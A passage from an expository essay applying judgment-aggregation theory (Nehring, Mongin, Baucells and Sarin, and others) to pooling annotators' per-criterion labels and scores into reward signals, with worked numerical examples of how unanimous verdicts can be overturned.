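Suppose a monotone rule has at least five criteria, and no single criterion is necessary or sufficient for a pass. The theorem then implies that every non-dictatorial separable rule for combining the annotators' judgments overturns some unanimous verdict. Developers can't avoid this conflict by choosing better thresholds or weighting the annotators more carefully.

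If a criterion is necessary or sufficient by itself, one can set it aside and examine the remaining rule, repeating this until no such criterion is left. It then matters whether any criteria remain and how large their decisive sets are.

| Combination rule | Example | Separable rules that respect unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria left | All K criteria are necessary | Some treat annotators equally, and no one has a veto if the panel is large enough |
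| Decisive sets of at most two left | Safe, and two of three other criteria | Some treat annotators equally, but at least one annotator always has a veto on some criterion |
| Larger decisive sets left | Safe, and three of four other criteria | One annotator alone decides at least some of the criteria |

The veto in the second row is unavoidable even on a large panel. Suppose a response must be safe and meet two of the criteria b, c and d. Fifty annotators find it safe but accept only b of the others. Another fifty find it safe but accept only c. One more annotator accepts b and c but considers the response unsafe. All 101 annotators fail it. With majority voting on the other criteria, b and c each pass by 51 to 50. Since 100 annotators consider the response safe, it would pass even with a 99% threshold for safety. The group can respect the unanimous verdict only if a single objection on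 safety is enough to fail a response.

Some developers may want each annotator to have a veto on safety, but the theorem requires it regardless of how important safety is. If relevance were the necessary criterion, each annotator would need a veto on relevance instead.

Reporting how many criteria a response meets, instead of a pass or fail, makes agreement harder to preserve. In the painkiller table, each annotator counts two criteria as met, but majority votes on the individual criteria give a count of three. Nehring notes that with three or more criteria, only a dictatorial rule always preserves a unanimous count. With weighted numerical scores, averages can preserve agreement that majority votes destroy.

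### Specialists for each criterion

Developers may want to assign criteria to different people, such as medical accuracy to doctors and tone to writers. Nehring proves that if two criteria have no judge in common, a conflict is possible under any monotone combination rule.

He adapts an example from Franz Dietrich and Christian List. To pass, a response must be both accurate and safe. A fact-checker alone decides accuracy, and a safety specialist alone decides safety. The fact-checker thinks the response is accurate but unsafe, and the safety specialist thinks it is safe but inaccurate. Both would fail it, but it passes because each approves it on the criterion they decide.

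Dividing the work less strictly doesn't remove the problem. Suppose every annotator votes on every criterion, but doctors' votes count for more on accuracy and writers' votes count for more on tone. If the rule treats passes and fails symmetrically on each criterion, it respects every unanimous verdict only if the same groups of annotators can decide every criterion. The weights can therefore differ between criteria without overriding a unanimous verdict only if the differences never change which side wins a vote.

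This is weaker evidence against specialists than it may seem. We usually rely on them because they know more about their own criterion. If the fact-checker knows little about safety, neither their worry about safety nor the overall verdict they base on it adds much to the safety specialist's approval. Nehring's assumption that everyone knows everyone else's judgments removes much of this reason for using specialists. In practice, a specialist who judges only one criterion never gives an overall verdict, so the labels would not reveal a conflict.

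### Giving up separate pooling or a complete rule

A group can always respect unanimous verdicts if it stops pooling verdicts on each criterion separately. Nehring describes a "maxmin" rule that considers every consistent combination of verdicts on the criteria and the overall question. The rule scores each combination by the number of annotators who support its least-supported verdict, then chooses the combination with the highest score. A combination that contradicts a unanimous verdict scores zero, while any annotator's own combination scores at least one, so the rule never overturns a unanimous verdict.

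The drawback is that a change of mind about one criterion can alter the verdict on another. Suppose seven annotators judge whether a response is accurate and safe, and it must be both to pass. Two consider it accurate and safe, two only safe, one only accurate, and two neither. The maxmin rule finds it inaccurate but safe, and each of these verdicts has four supporters. The two annotators who considered it neither then decide that it is accurate after all. Accuracy now has five supporters and safety still has four, but five annotators still fail the response overall. The rule therefore has to reject one criterion, and it rejects safety because safety has less support. The group now considers the response unsafe, although nobody changed their mind about safety. Nehring calls such a verdict a rationalisation after the fact. If per-criterion labels are meant to explain why a response passed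 or failed, such a verdict does little to help.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a combination rule that doesn't settle every case. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Justifiable Group Choice*, give the example of a journal whose referees judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is original. An incorrect paper must be rejected, and a correct and original one must be accepted. A paper that is correct but unoriginal can go either way, so each referee also makes a separate recommendation.

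The editor can then take majority votes on correctness and on publication, and call the paper original only if every referee does. If they all do, each referee's recommendation depends only on whether they find the paper correct, so the two majorities agree. If they don't, a majority that finds the paper incorrect will also recommend rejection, and a paper judged correct but unoriginal may be either accepted or rejected. The published reasons never contradict the decision, and the decision matches any unanimous recommendation.

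For annotation, this means collecting both overall and per-criterion labels and allowing some discretion in how they relate. It suits a developer who wants to justify decisions by criteria, but not one who wants the criteria to determine the reward. It also gives every referee a veto on originality, and Nehring and Puppe show that no other rule that treats the referees equally would work in this example.

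### Mongin's theorem

Nehring's results concern one combination rule at a time. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, considers groups that draw several conclusions from the same basic judgments. Such a group can face an impossibility even when each conclusion would be safe on its own.

Suppose annotators check whether a response names a real target, gives working instructions and urges someone to act. A response with any of these features raises at least one safety flag and goes to a reviewer. One with all three meets every criterion for a severe violation, and the developers block it. Each feature counts towards both conclusions.

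To protect unanimous verdicts about severe violations, the group should accept a feature only if more than two thirds of the annotators report it. But if three annotators each report a different single feature, the group raises no flag even though all three think the response needs one, because no feature has more than one third of the votes.

The group could instead accept any feature that at least one third of the annotators report. This protects unanimous verdicts about flags. But if each annotator reports two of the three features and each feature is omitted by a different third of the annotators, every feature gets two thirds of the votes. The group then accepts all three and finds a severe violation that no annotator found. Using different thresholds for different features doesn't help, because by Nehring's inequalities the thresholds would have to add up to at least 2 to protect unanimous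 verdicts about severe violations and at most 1 to protect those about flags.

Mongin proves that nothing short of dictatorship resolves this. The theorem assumes that the group always reaches complete and consistent judgments, whatever rational judgments its members hold, and it imposes two conditions:

- The group's verdict on each basic proposition depends only on the individuals' verdicts on that proposition.
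- If everyone accepts any proposition on the agenda, basic or compound, so does the group.

The agenda, which is the set of propositions to judge, must also be rich enough. It has to include every basic proposition that appears in its compound ones, and it has to meet three further requirements:

1. A chain of inferences connects any verdict on a basic proposition to any other, possibly with the help of other propositions on the agenda.
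2. At least one such inference works in only one direction.
3. Some propositions on the agenda allow any one of three basic verdicts to be true alone, but don't allow all three to be false.

The three features, together with the conclusions "at least one" and "all three", meet these requirements. Without the "at least one" conclusion, the first requirement fails because the absence of one feature then implies nothing about the others. A group with only the "all three" conclusion can therefore use a supermajority.

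The proof of the theorem has three main steps:

1. The group must treat all basic verdicts alike. Suppose the same people accept two basic verdicts, and everyone accepts the other propositions needed to infer the second verdict from the first. The group accepts those propositions because they are unanimous. If it accepts the first verdict, it must therefore accept the second.
2. Let everyone start by denying the first feature, then switch to affirming it one at a time. At some person, the group's verdict changes. Now let that person report only the first feature, everyone before them only the second, and everyone after them only the third. Everyone agrees that there is at least one feature, so the group must accept one. But the people before the pivotal person were too few to change the verdict, and the people after them can't outvote the rest. The group has to accept the first feature, which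 only the pivotal person reports.
3. The one-way inference ensures that further support never reverses a verdict. The pivotal person therefore gets their way whoever else agrees with them, and by the first step this holds for every basic proposition.

Nehring considers this impossibility less troubling than his own, because a group can adapt its pooling rule to the decision it faces. Developers could use a high threshold for severe violations and a low one for flags. Each conclusion would then match any unanimous verdict, but the developers would have no single record of which features the response has. The same report that a response contains working instructions might count toward a flag but not toward a severe violation. Separate thresholds don't create this problem if flags and criteria concern different features.

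Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, generalise the theorem to groups that aggregate judgments separately on each premise in any chosen set, and identify exactly when this leads to dictatorship over those premises. They find that a group allowed to leave some questions open can avoid a single dictator but not an oligarchy, a fixed set of people whose shared verdicts the group adopts. When the oligarchy includes every annotator, all are treated equally, but the group decides a criterion only if they all agree on it.

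### Which condition to blame

One of Mongin's two conditions must be dropped, and he thinks it should be unanimity. Earlier theorems required a group to pool judgments separately on compound propositions as well as basic ones. Mongin thinks this was unreasonable, because a group should consider why people accept a compound proposition, and their reasons lie in its parts. The objection doesn't apply to a basic proposition, because the agenda contains no further reasons for it. However, a criterion that looks basic may have parts of its own.

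The unanimity condition covers compound propositions, and Mongin thinks it fails for the same reason that separate pooling did. In the painkiller table, all three annotators accept that the response is inaccurate, unsafe or irrelevant. But each accepts a different one of these three claims, which the other two reject. Their agreement is spurious in the sense of Mongin's earlier work on the Pareto principle, except that here the annotators disagree about criteria rather than beliefs and values.

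Mongin supports this diagnosis with another result, which doesn't require separate pooling. Suppose the agenda includes every "at least one of these" statement that combines as many basic verdicts as there are people. If the group respects every unanimous verdict, its judgments must match some individual's in every case, though not always the same individual's. If they matched no one's, we could pick from each person a basic verdict that the group rejects, and form the statement that at least one of these verdicts is true. Everyone would accept that statement, so the group would have to accept it too while rejecting every part of it, which is inconsistent. Mongin thinks a condition that leads so close to dictatorship by itself can't be very appealing.

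He would therefore require the group to respect unanimity only on basic propositions. Majority voting on each criterion meets that requirement, so criterion-first pooling becomes acceptable again, even when it passes a response that every annotator failed.

This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. The theorem shows that the conditions conflict on rich agendas, and a developer with a single list of necessary criteria can keep both by raising the threshold. Nehring doesn't reject unanimity in general either, and thinks its force depends on whether the judges have a personal stake in the decision or are only responsible for it. In the painkiller case, Mongin's argument explains why the annotators' agreement doesn't oblige the developers to fail the response. It doesn't show that the response is good, since each majority that supports it includes an annotator who found a different fault.

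## Scored criteria and weighted sums

A pass-or-fail verdict does not record how good or bad an annotator finds a response. In the painkiller table, each objection counted as one vote, whether it concerned a small mistake or a dangerous dose. Numerical scores record this, and developers often compute the reward as a weighted sum of them. With a weighted sum, criterion-first pooling respects unanimous preferences as long as the annotators all use the same weights or all give the same scores. It can overturn a unanimous preference if annotators differ in both, or if the combination rule is not a sum.

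### The covariance between weights and scores

Suppose each annotator scores responses A and B on every criterion. For each criterion, let d be A's score minus B's, and let w be the weight the annotator gives that criterion. An annotator's total is the sum of w × d over all criteria, and it is positive if the annotator prefers A.

Annotator-first pooling averages these totals. Criterion-first pooling averages the weights and the score differences separately, multiplies the two averages for each criterion, and adds up the results. To compare the two, take one criterion and write each annotator's weight as the mean weight w̄ plus a deviation Δw, and each score difference as the mean d̄ plus a deviation Δd. Their product is

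(w̄ + Δw) × (d̄ + Δd) = w̄·d̄ + w̄·Δd + d̄·Δw + Δw·Δd.

Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we average over annotators. The average of the last term is the covariance between weights and score differences. Adding up the criteria gives

average of the annotators' totals = sum of (mean weight × mean score difference) + sum of the covariances.

This is the same identity as for pooled beliefs and values, with weights in place of probabilities. The covariance is positive if annotators who care more about a criterion also tend to score A more favourably on it. It is zero if all annotators give the criterion the same weight, or if they all see the same difference between A and B. If it is zero on every criterion, both orders of pooling give the same number, and that number is positive whenever every annotator prefers A. Scoring everything one point lower than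 the other annotators does not change the result, because only the differences between A's and B's scores matter.

### When both weights and scores differ

The next table shows two annotators who disagree about both.

| | Accuracy, A minus B | Safety, A minus B | Weight of accuracy | Weight of safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
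| Criterion-first pooling | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Both annotators prefer A by 0.5, but the pooled result favours B by 0.3, a gap of 0.8. On each criterion, each annotator's weight differs from the mean weight by 0.4, and their score difference differs from the mean score difference by 1 in the same direction. The covariance between weight and score difference is therefore 0.4 on each criterion, and the two covariances add up to the gap.

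A would still lose under any other positive common weights because it has the lower mean score on both criteria. Developers might instead fit one pair of weights to the annotators' totals. The only pair that reproduces both totals is about −0.83 for each criterion, which would penalise accuracy and safety although both annotators value them. A fit to many responses would probably be less extreme.

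The reversal isn't clearly a mistake, because the annotators' reasons conflict. Either annotator would prefer B by 1.1 if they accepted the other's scores but kept their own weights. Both would prefer B under any positive weights if they accepted the mean scores.

Annotators who compared notes would not always settle on the mean of their scores. Suppose two annotators each find a different factual error and take one point off for accuracy. The mean also takes off one point, but someone who knew about both errors would presumably take off two. *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (Bradley, 2007) shows that averages of probabilities have the same problem.

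The identity also limits how large a lead criterion-first pooling can overturn, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose that on each of two criteria, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the score differences have a standard deviation of 1. The covariances then add up to at most 0.2, so criterion-first pooling can't overturn a unanimous preference with an average lead above 0.2. In the table, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 1, and the weights and score differences are perfectly correlated, so the effect is as large as those standard deviations allow.

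### Letting the weights decide who scores

Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, show how a group can keep a weighted sum and still respect unanimous preferences. If all members have equal influence, the group's weight for a criterion is the ordinary average of their weights. But the group's score on that criterion is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

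where s is a member's score and w is the weight that member gives the criterion. In the example, A's pooled lead on accuracy becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−1.3) = 0.5. The lead on safety is also 0.5, so A wins by 0.5, as both annotators think it should.

With this formula, the annotators who care most about safety have the most influence on a response's pooled safety score. This makes sense if people give more weight to what they understand, but caring about safety doesn't make someone good at judging it. The pooled scores also change when annotators change their weights but not their individual scores. If Annotator 2 weighted both criteria equally, for example, A's lead on accuracy would fall from 0.5 to slightly below zero.

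### Agreement on every criterion

Shared scores remove the covariance, but they don't determine which response should win. Suppose three annotators all score A one point higher than B on accuracy and one point lower on safety. Two of them give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, so each prefers A by 0.2. The third gives accuracy 0.2 and safety 0.8, and so prefers B by 0.6. A majority prefers A, but averaging the weights gives about 0.47 for accuracy and 0.53 for safety, which puts B ahead by about 0.07.

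Averaging the three totals also puts B ahead by 0.07, so the order of pooling makes no difference here. Averaging gives the third annotator's stronger preference more influence than a vote would, since a vote counts all three preferences equally. This is fair only if a lead of 0.6 means the same to each annotator. Developers who collected only scores would see perfect agreement and no sign that the annotators disagreed about which response was better.

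If every annotator scores response A at least as high as response B on every criterion, A's reward will be at least as high as B's under any increasing combination rule, meaning one in which a higher score on a criterion never lowers the reward. This is because A's mean score is at least as high as B's on every criterion. The annotators' weights don't matter, and the rule doesn't have to be a sum. If the rule is strictly increasing, A's reward is higher than B's when at least one annotator scores A higher on some criterion. This guarantee doesn't cover pairs in which each response is better on some criterion, and those are the pairs for which the combination rule matters.

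### Means and medians

Developers may prefer medians to means because a single careless score can't move a median far. But medians cause the same conflict as majority votes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 4, the reward is the sum of three scores, and every annotator gives B a 3 on each criterion.

| | A's accuracy | A's safety | A's relevance | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
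| Annotator 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Annotator 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Means | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | 9 |
| Medians | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

All three annotators prefer B, but using median scores puts A ahead by three points because the annotators' zeros don't change the medians. Using mean scores keeps B ahead because each zero lowers the mean for its criterion.

Median weights can fail in the same way even if everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose A is one point better than B on three criteria and five points worse on a fourth. Three annotators each put a weight of 0.9 on a different one of the first three criteria and 0.1 on the fourth, so each prefers A by 0.4. The median weight is zero on each of the first three criteria and 0.1 on the fourth, so B gets the higher weighted sum.

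Claussen and Røisland (2005), in *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma*, studied the same choice for groups such as interest-rate committees, whose members estimate several quantities and use a shared formula to turn them into a decision. The group can average the estimates and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each member's estimates and then average the resulting decisions. Claussen and Røisland proved that the two orders always give the same result if the formula is linear, and that for any other formula some sets of estimates make the results differ. If the group uses medians instead of averages, the results can differ even when the formula is a simple sum of two or more quantities. *A Quantitative Discursive Dilemma* (2007) considers other pooling methods that treat each quantity separately and all quantities alike, and finds that whether the results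 match again depends on the formula.

### The worst score and the ideal length

Developers can also take the minimum of the scores, so that a response's overall score is its lowest score on any criterion. They might choose this rule so that a high score for relevance can't make up for a low score for safety. It is a numerical version of requiring a response to meet every criterion. In *Numerical Judgment Aggregation*, Smits (2025) uses it this way to calculate the degree to which two statements are both true, when each has a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

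Suppose one annotator scores response A 1 for accuracy and 0 for safety, and another scores it 0 for accuracy and 1 for safety. Both score response B 0.3 on each criterion. Under the minimum rule, which values a response by its lowest score, A is worth 0 to each annotator and B is worth 0.3, so both prefer B. But criterion-first pooling averages the annotators' scores on each criterion before applying the rule. A's averages are both 0.5, so A gets a reward of 0.5 and ranks above B, which gets 0.3. The annotators share a rule that has no weights for them to disagree about.

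Under the minimum rule, averaging annotators' scores on each criterion and then taking the lowest average never gives a lower reward than averaging the annotators' own minimums. An annotator's score on any criterion is at least as high as that annotator's minimum, so the mean score on each criterion is at least as high as the mean of the minimums. The reward is higher when annotators find different flaws. Developers who chose the minimum rule to make serious flaws decisive would then end up with a reward that penalizes those flaws less than they intended.

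They could avoid this by also taking the minimum across annotators. In the example, A then gets 0 and B gets 0.3. This method preserves every unanimous preference. If every annotator prefers B, the one who gives B its lowest total gives A an even lower total, so B's minimum is higher than A's. But the method lets any annotator pull down a response's result with one low score, much as the strictest pass-or-fail thresholds do.

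Even a single criterion can cause trouble if its ideal value is in the middle of the scale. Suppose annotators score length from −2 (far too short) to 2 (far too long), and the penalty is the square of the score. One annotator scores A at −1 and the other scores it at 1, so each would penalise it by 1. Their mean score is 0, which carries no penalty. If both score B at 0.5, each would penalise it by 0.25 and prefer it to A, but the pooled result favours A. Claussen and Røisland use a similar squared formula to show that the two orders of pooling can disagree about a single quantity.

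### Criteria that interact

Some criteria matter only in combination. For example, detail may help a user only if it is accurate. A simple way to handle this is to multiply the scores for detail and accuracy, so that a completely inaccurate response earns nothing for its detail.

In an example from Smits, three people each name two numbers whose product is 4, but the means of those numbers have a product of 6. The same numbers could be scores out of 5:

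| | A's accuracy | A's detail | A's product | B's accuracy | B's detail | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Annotator 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Means | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Everyone prefers B, which is short and fully accurate, but A scores higher under criterion-first pooling. The covariance identity explains this too, with the covariance now between two criteria. A's average product is 4, which is the product of its means, 6, plus a covariance of −2. The covariance is negative because the annotators who find A detailed also find it inaccurate.

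Baucells and Sarin consider a more flexible formula,

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + k·s₁s₂,

in which k is positive if the criteria reinforce each other and negative if they can replace each other. If all members share the scores, the group can average the weights and the values of k, and its formula keeps the same form. If their scores differ, no set of pooled scores makes this possible in general. Multiplying the pooled accuracy score by the pooled detail score produces terms that combine one member's view of accuracy with another's view of detail, and no member's own total contains such a term. Weighting the scores by how much each member cares about a criterion, which worked for sums, therefore doesn't work here.

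Interactions between criteria can also undermine the guarantee that if all annotators rate A at least as high as B on every criterion, they won't prefer B overall. If more detail makes an inaccurate response worse, the rule that combines the criteria isn't always increasing in detail. All annotators could then agree that A and B are equally inaccurate and that A is more detailed, and prefer B because it has less detail.

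### Why sums are special

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove a theorem that explains these failures. Their own applications concern consumption over time and welfare under uncertainty, but the mathematics applies to any table of numbers. Suppose each possible response has a table of scores, with a row for each annotator and a column for each criterion, and developers want to rank these tables. The theorem has four conditions:

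- **Rows.** Each annotator's possible rows have a fixed ranking. If two tables differ only in that annotator's scores, the one with the better row ranks higher, whatever the other annotators' scores are.
- **Columns.** The same holds for each criterion and its possible columns.
- **Single scores.** Raising any one score improves the table.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the scores never make the ranking jump.

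If the set of possible tables is rich enough, the ranking must come from a sum with one term for each cell. The terms can have different weights and don't have to be linear, but each can depend on only one score, so accuracy multiplied by detail can't be a term. This result doesn't cover ranking tables by their lowest score, because raising any other score doesn't improve the table.

The proof uses the fact that every row overlaps every column in one cell. The economist William Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups of cells can each be ranked independently of everything else, so can their overlap, their union and the parts outside the overlap. Applying his result repeatedly to rows and columns shows that every group of cells can be ranked independently. A theorem by Gérard Debreu then yields the sum.

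The row condition implies the Pareto principle if each row is ranked by its annotator's own preferences. If everyone prefers A, we can turn B's table into A's by replacing one annotator's row at a time, and each replacement is an improvement. Multiplying mean weights by mean scores also produces a sum, so it meets all four conditions. But it ranks each annotator's row by the mean weights instead of the annotator's own, which is why it could reverse a preference shared by two annotators with different weights.

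Mongin and Pivato then prove a stronger result. If the developers also rank columns in the same way for every criterion, for example by their plain mean, all annotators must give the criteria the same weights, though each may use the scoring scale differently. No uniform way of pooling the scores can therefore respect everyone's ranking if the annotators' weights differ. Baucells and Sarin avoid this result by pooling each criterion differently.

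Mongin and Pivato acknowledge that the theorem can support opposite conclusions. Someone who finds all four conditions compelling can use it to argue for sums, while someone who thinks criteria interact has to reject at least one condition. Economists faced a similar choice with consumer goods, since a sum of separate utilities can't represent goods that complement or substitute for one another.

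### Choosing which order to protect

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, conclude that if a ranking allows any interaction between cells but keeps the conditions on single scores and continuity, it can meet the row condition or the column condition, but not both. They argue that the same problem underlies many debates in economics, and they note its similarity to the doctrinal paradox.

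The choice is easy to make by accident. Suppose developers add up each annotator's scores for accuracy and safety, then give extra weight to the less satisfied of two annotators. They mean to be fair to annotators, not to make the criteria interact. An example that Li and colleagues give about payments at two dates supplies the numbers:

| Safety scores from the two annotators | Totals if accuracy scores are 1 and 0 | Totals if accuracy scores are 0 and 1 | Better accuracy scores |
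|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Which accuracy scores are better depends on the safety scores, so the developers can no longer pool accuracy separately.

Developers could instead pool each criterion separately, using the mean score for accuracy but, out of caution, the lowest score for safety. Suppose one annotator gives A a 4 for accuracy and a 1 for safety, the other gives A a 1 for accuracy and a 4 for safety, and both give B a 2 on each. If each annotator adds the two scores, both prefer A by 5 to 4. The pooled result is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B, so the developers' caution ranks B higher even though both annotators prefer A.

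Li and colleagues recommend keeping the condition for whichever dimension is least likely to involve real interactions. They think interactions are least plausible between mutually exclusive uncertain events, and less plausible between different people than between different times in one person's life. They don't give criteria a fixed place in this order because their place depends on what the criteria are. For annotation, their advice suggests letting each annotator combine accuracy and detail before pooling, because the two clearly interact. It is less helpful when the criteria are unrelated.

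They also suggest ways of presenting choices that reduce unwanted interactions, such as putting each question on its own page. Separate pages for accuracy and detail might stop an annotator's impression of one from affecting their score for the other. But inaccurate detail still wouldn't be useful, so developers would still need a rule for combining the scores that accounts for that interaction.

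### Whose weights the developer uses

Many developers avoid differences in weights by fixing one set themselves, which makes the covariance zero. Criterion-first pooling then gives the average total that annotators would reach if they all used the developer's weights.

The weights a developer uses to combine scores into a reward may not match any annotator's priorities. Suppose all annotators score A one point higher than B on accuracy and one point lower on safety, and all give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, so they prefer A by 0.2. If the developer reverses the weights, the reward favors B by 0.2, even though the annotators agree on every score, every weight and the final ranking.

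Wang and colleagues tuned the HelpSteer2 weights to a benchmark, so the weights reflect that benchmark's priorities, which may differ from those of the annotators who supplied the scores.

A developer may still have good reason to set the weights. Baucells and Sarin describe a division of labour in which independent experts score each option and a committee decides how much each criterion matters. Developers are responsible for how their model behaves, so they can reasonably take on the committee's role. But the reward combines the annotators' scores according to the developer's priorities, so calling it a measure of what the annotators prefer would be misleading.

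Developers who want to use the annotators' priorities have to ask for them. Baucells and Sarin suggest having pairs of people agree on weights. In one example, the first person gives three criteria weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They agree on 0.22 for the first criterion, which is 60% of the way from the first person's weight to the second's. This gives the second person 60% of the influence on every criterion, so the other two weights must be 0.36 and 0.42.

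Two people agreeing on weights can't bargain over each weight separately, because they might end up with weights that favour a response they both consider worse. Baucells and Sarin advise showing both people the weights and rankings that follow from their compromise, so they can revise it if they dislike the result. A chain of these two-person agreements that connects everyone determines the weights for the whole group.

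## Disagreement hidden inside a single criterion

Annotators can agree on a single criterion for conflicting reasons, just as they can on an overall preference. Criterion-first pooling ignores those reasons, so if every annotator marks a response as harmless, the pooled verdict is "harmless".

### A forecast and a value in one label

In the sibling example, response A advised the user to write a frank letter. Suppose developers now ask annotators only to rate how harmful that advice is, from 0 to 1. Each annotator has to predict the letter's effect and judge how bad it would be. Annotator 1 expects the letter to end contact, which they consider harmless, and would consider reconciliation harmful. Annotator 2 expects the letter to lead to reconciliation and would consider the end of contact harmful.

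| | Probability that contact ends | Harm if contact ends | Harm if the siblings reconcile | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Averaged forecasts and harms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both annotators report a harm of 0.1, but either would report 0.9 if they accepted the other's forecast and kept their own view of the sibling. Averaging their forecasts and harms separately gives a harm of 0.5. Developers who block responses with a harm above 0.3 would therefore block the advice if they averaged this way, but allow it if they averaged the two labels.

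Even a criterion that involves no values can have several parts. Suppose a response about a painkiller gives a dose, a daily maximum and an interval between doses, and counts as accurate only if all three figures are right. If three annotators each doubt a different figure, all of them mark the response as inaccurate, although two of the three accept each figure. The earlier example had the same conflict between the votes on accuracy, safety and relevance and the overall verdict, but here it occurs within accuracy alone. A vote on accuracy is criterion-first pooling for the whole response, but it is also annotator-first pooling for the three figures, because each annotator combines their judgments of the figures before voting. Splitting a verdict into criteria may therefore only move the conflict inside the criteria.

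### Where to stop splitting

Mongin considered this difficulty in the paper that contains his 2008 theorem. He thinks a group may pool basic propositions separately because its language cannot express any further reasons for them, but a richer language may be able to. His example is the statement that it should be the case that either the budget is balanced or marijuana is legal. Ordinary propositional logic has no symbol for "should", so it can only treat the whole statement as basic. A logic of obligation can break it up. If that logic also has an axiom that reduces an obligation to do one of two things to an obligation to do a particular one, it can express that some people accept the statement because they think the budget should be balanced, and others because they think marijuana should be legal.

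Mongin replies that the richer logic has its own basic propositions, such as "the budget is balanced", and that the case for separate pooling applies to those. No logic is the most powerful, so there is always some level at which the argument works.

That reply is too weak for annotation because it shows that every language has basic propositions, but not that people who agree on them do so for compatible reasons. Mongin would also require a group to respect unanimity only on basic propositions. Whether a unanimous verdict of "harmful" binds the developers would then depend on how finely they had written the rubric, even if no annotator's views had changed.

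Splitting a criterion as far as possible isn't a good answer either, because there is no natural place to stop. The forecast about the letter depends on the sibling's temper, the user's tone and much else. Splitting also makes it more likely that majority voting on each criterion will pass a response that every annotator failed. With independent verdicts, this happened far more often with ten necessary criteria than with three.

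A more practical test is whether the hidden parts could change the label. Developers could ask a few annotators for their reasons, then ask each whether they would keep their label if another annotator were right about one of the parts. The letter fails this test because its harm would change from 0.1 to 0.9, so the developers should ask about the forecast and the values separately. If one annotator objects to an insult in a response and another to a threat, and neither disputes the other's point, developers can keep "harmful" as a single label. If the disputed part is a fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug, developers can look it up instead of pooling opinions.

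Mongin's account of reasons also suggests separating forecasts from values. In his earlier paper on spurious unanimity, Mongin considered a weaker Pareto principle that binds the observer only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. This would exclude the letter, but he rejected the principle because people can agree on a pure forecast and still give an observer good reason to believe the opposite.

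### Two white balls

In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer sees neither ball, but all three know the proportions and the procedure. The observer then asks each person separately whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

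Each person thinks the other probably drew a black ball, whatever color they drew themselves. Someone who drew a white ball therefore thinks the total number of white balls is probably one, and gives an even total a probability of only 5%. Someone who drew a black ball thinks the total is probably zero, and gives an even total a probability of 95%.

Suppose both people answer that an even total is unlikely. Only someone who drew a white ball would answer this way, so the observer can infer that both did. The total is therefore two, and the observer should be certain that it is even, although both people think that improbable. Averaging their probabilities would give 5%.

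The same case is a counterexample to the weaker Pareto principle. Suppose both people can bet on whether the total is even or odd, for a prize they value equally. Both prefer to bet on odd. They agree about the probabilities and the value of the prize, so the principle requires the observer to bet on odd as well, and the observer would lose.

Annotators could agree on a criterion for different reasons if they check different parts of a response. Suppose a response calculates a number in two steps, and an error in either step would flip the sign of the result. Two annotators each check a different step and find an error. Because such errors are rare, each assumes the other step is correct and marks the final answer as wrong. But the two errors cancel out, so the answer is right.

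### Three horses

Mongin and Pivato describe a related problem they call complementary ignorance. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) illustrates it with a race between three horses. Two people can choose between two bets. The first pays each of them $1 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the second pays each $1 if horse 3 wins. Both people initially think the horses have equal chances.

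The first person then learns privately that horse 1 cannot race, and gives horses 2 and 3 a probability of one half each. The second learns privately that horse 2 cannot race, and gives horses 1 and 3 a probability of one half each. Both are now indifferent between the bets. But horse 3 is the only one left, so it will win and the second bet is better.

Here both people want the same thing and give each bet the same chance of paying out. Gilboa and colleagues designed their restricted Pareto condition to exclude agreements like the duel, but it applies to this one and requires the group to be indifferent too. In Mongin and Pivato's own example, the condition even requires the group to choose the worse bet. Someone draws a card from a deck with a single Joker. Alice learns only that the card isn't black, and Bob learns only that it isn't red. Each gives the Joker a probability of 4% and prefers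 to bet against it, but their combined information shows that the card must be the Joker, because it is neither red nor black.

Averaging the probabilities in the horse race gives horse 3 a chance of one half. Brandl notes that geometric pooling gives the correct answer of 1, because a probability of zero from either person rules a horse out. But this requires both people to be completely certain. If each person still gave the withdrawn horse a 1% chance, geometric pooling would put horse 3 at about 78%, while someone who combined both pieces of news would put it at about 96%.

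Defenders of averaging might reply that it applies only to prior probabilities, which people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the line between a prior and an updated probability is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on what counts as background knowledge. An annotator's forecast about a response already draws on whatever that annotator has read or experienced.

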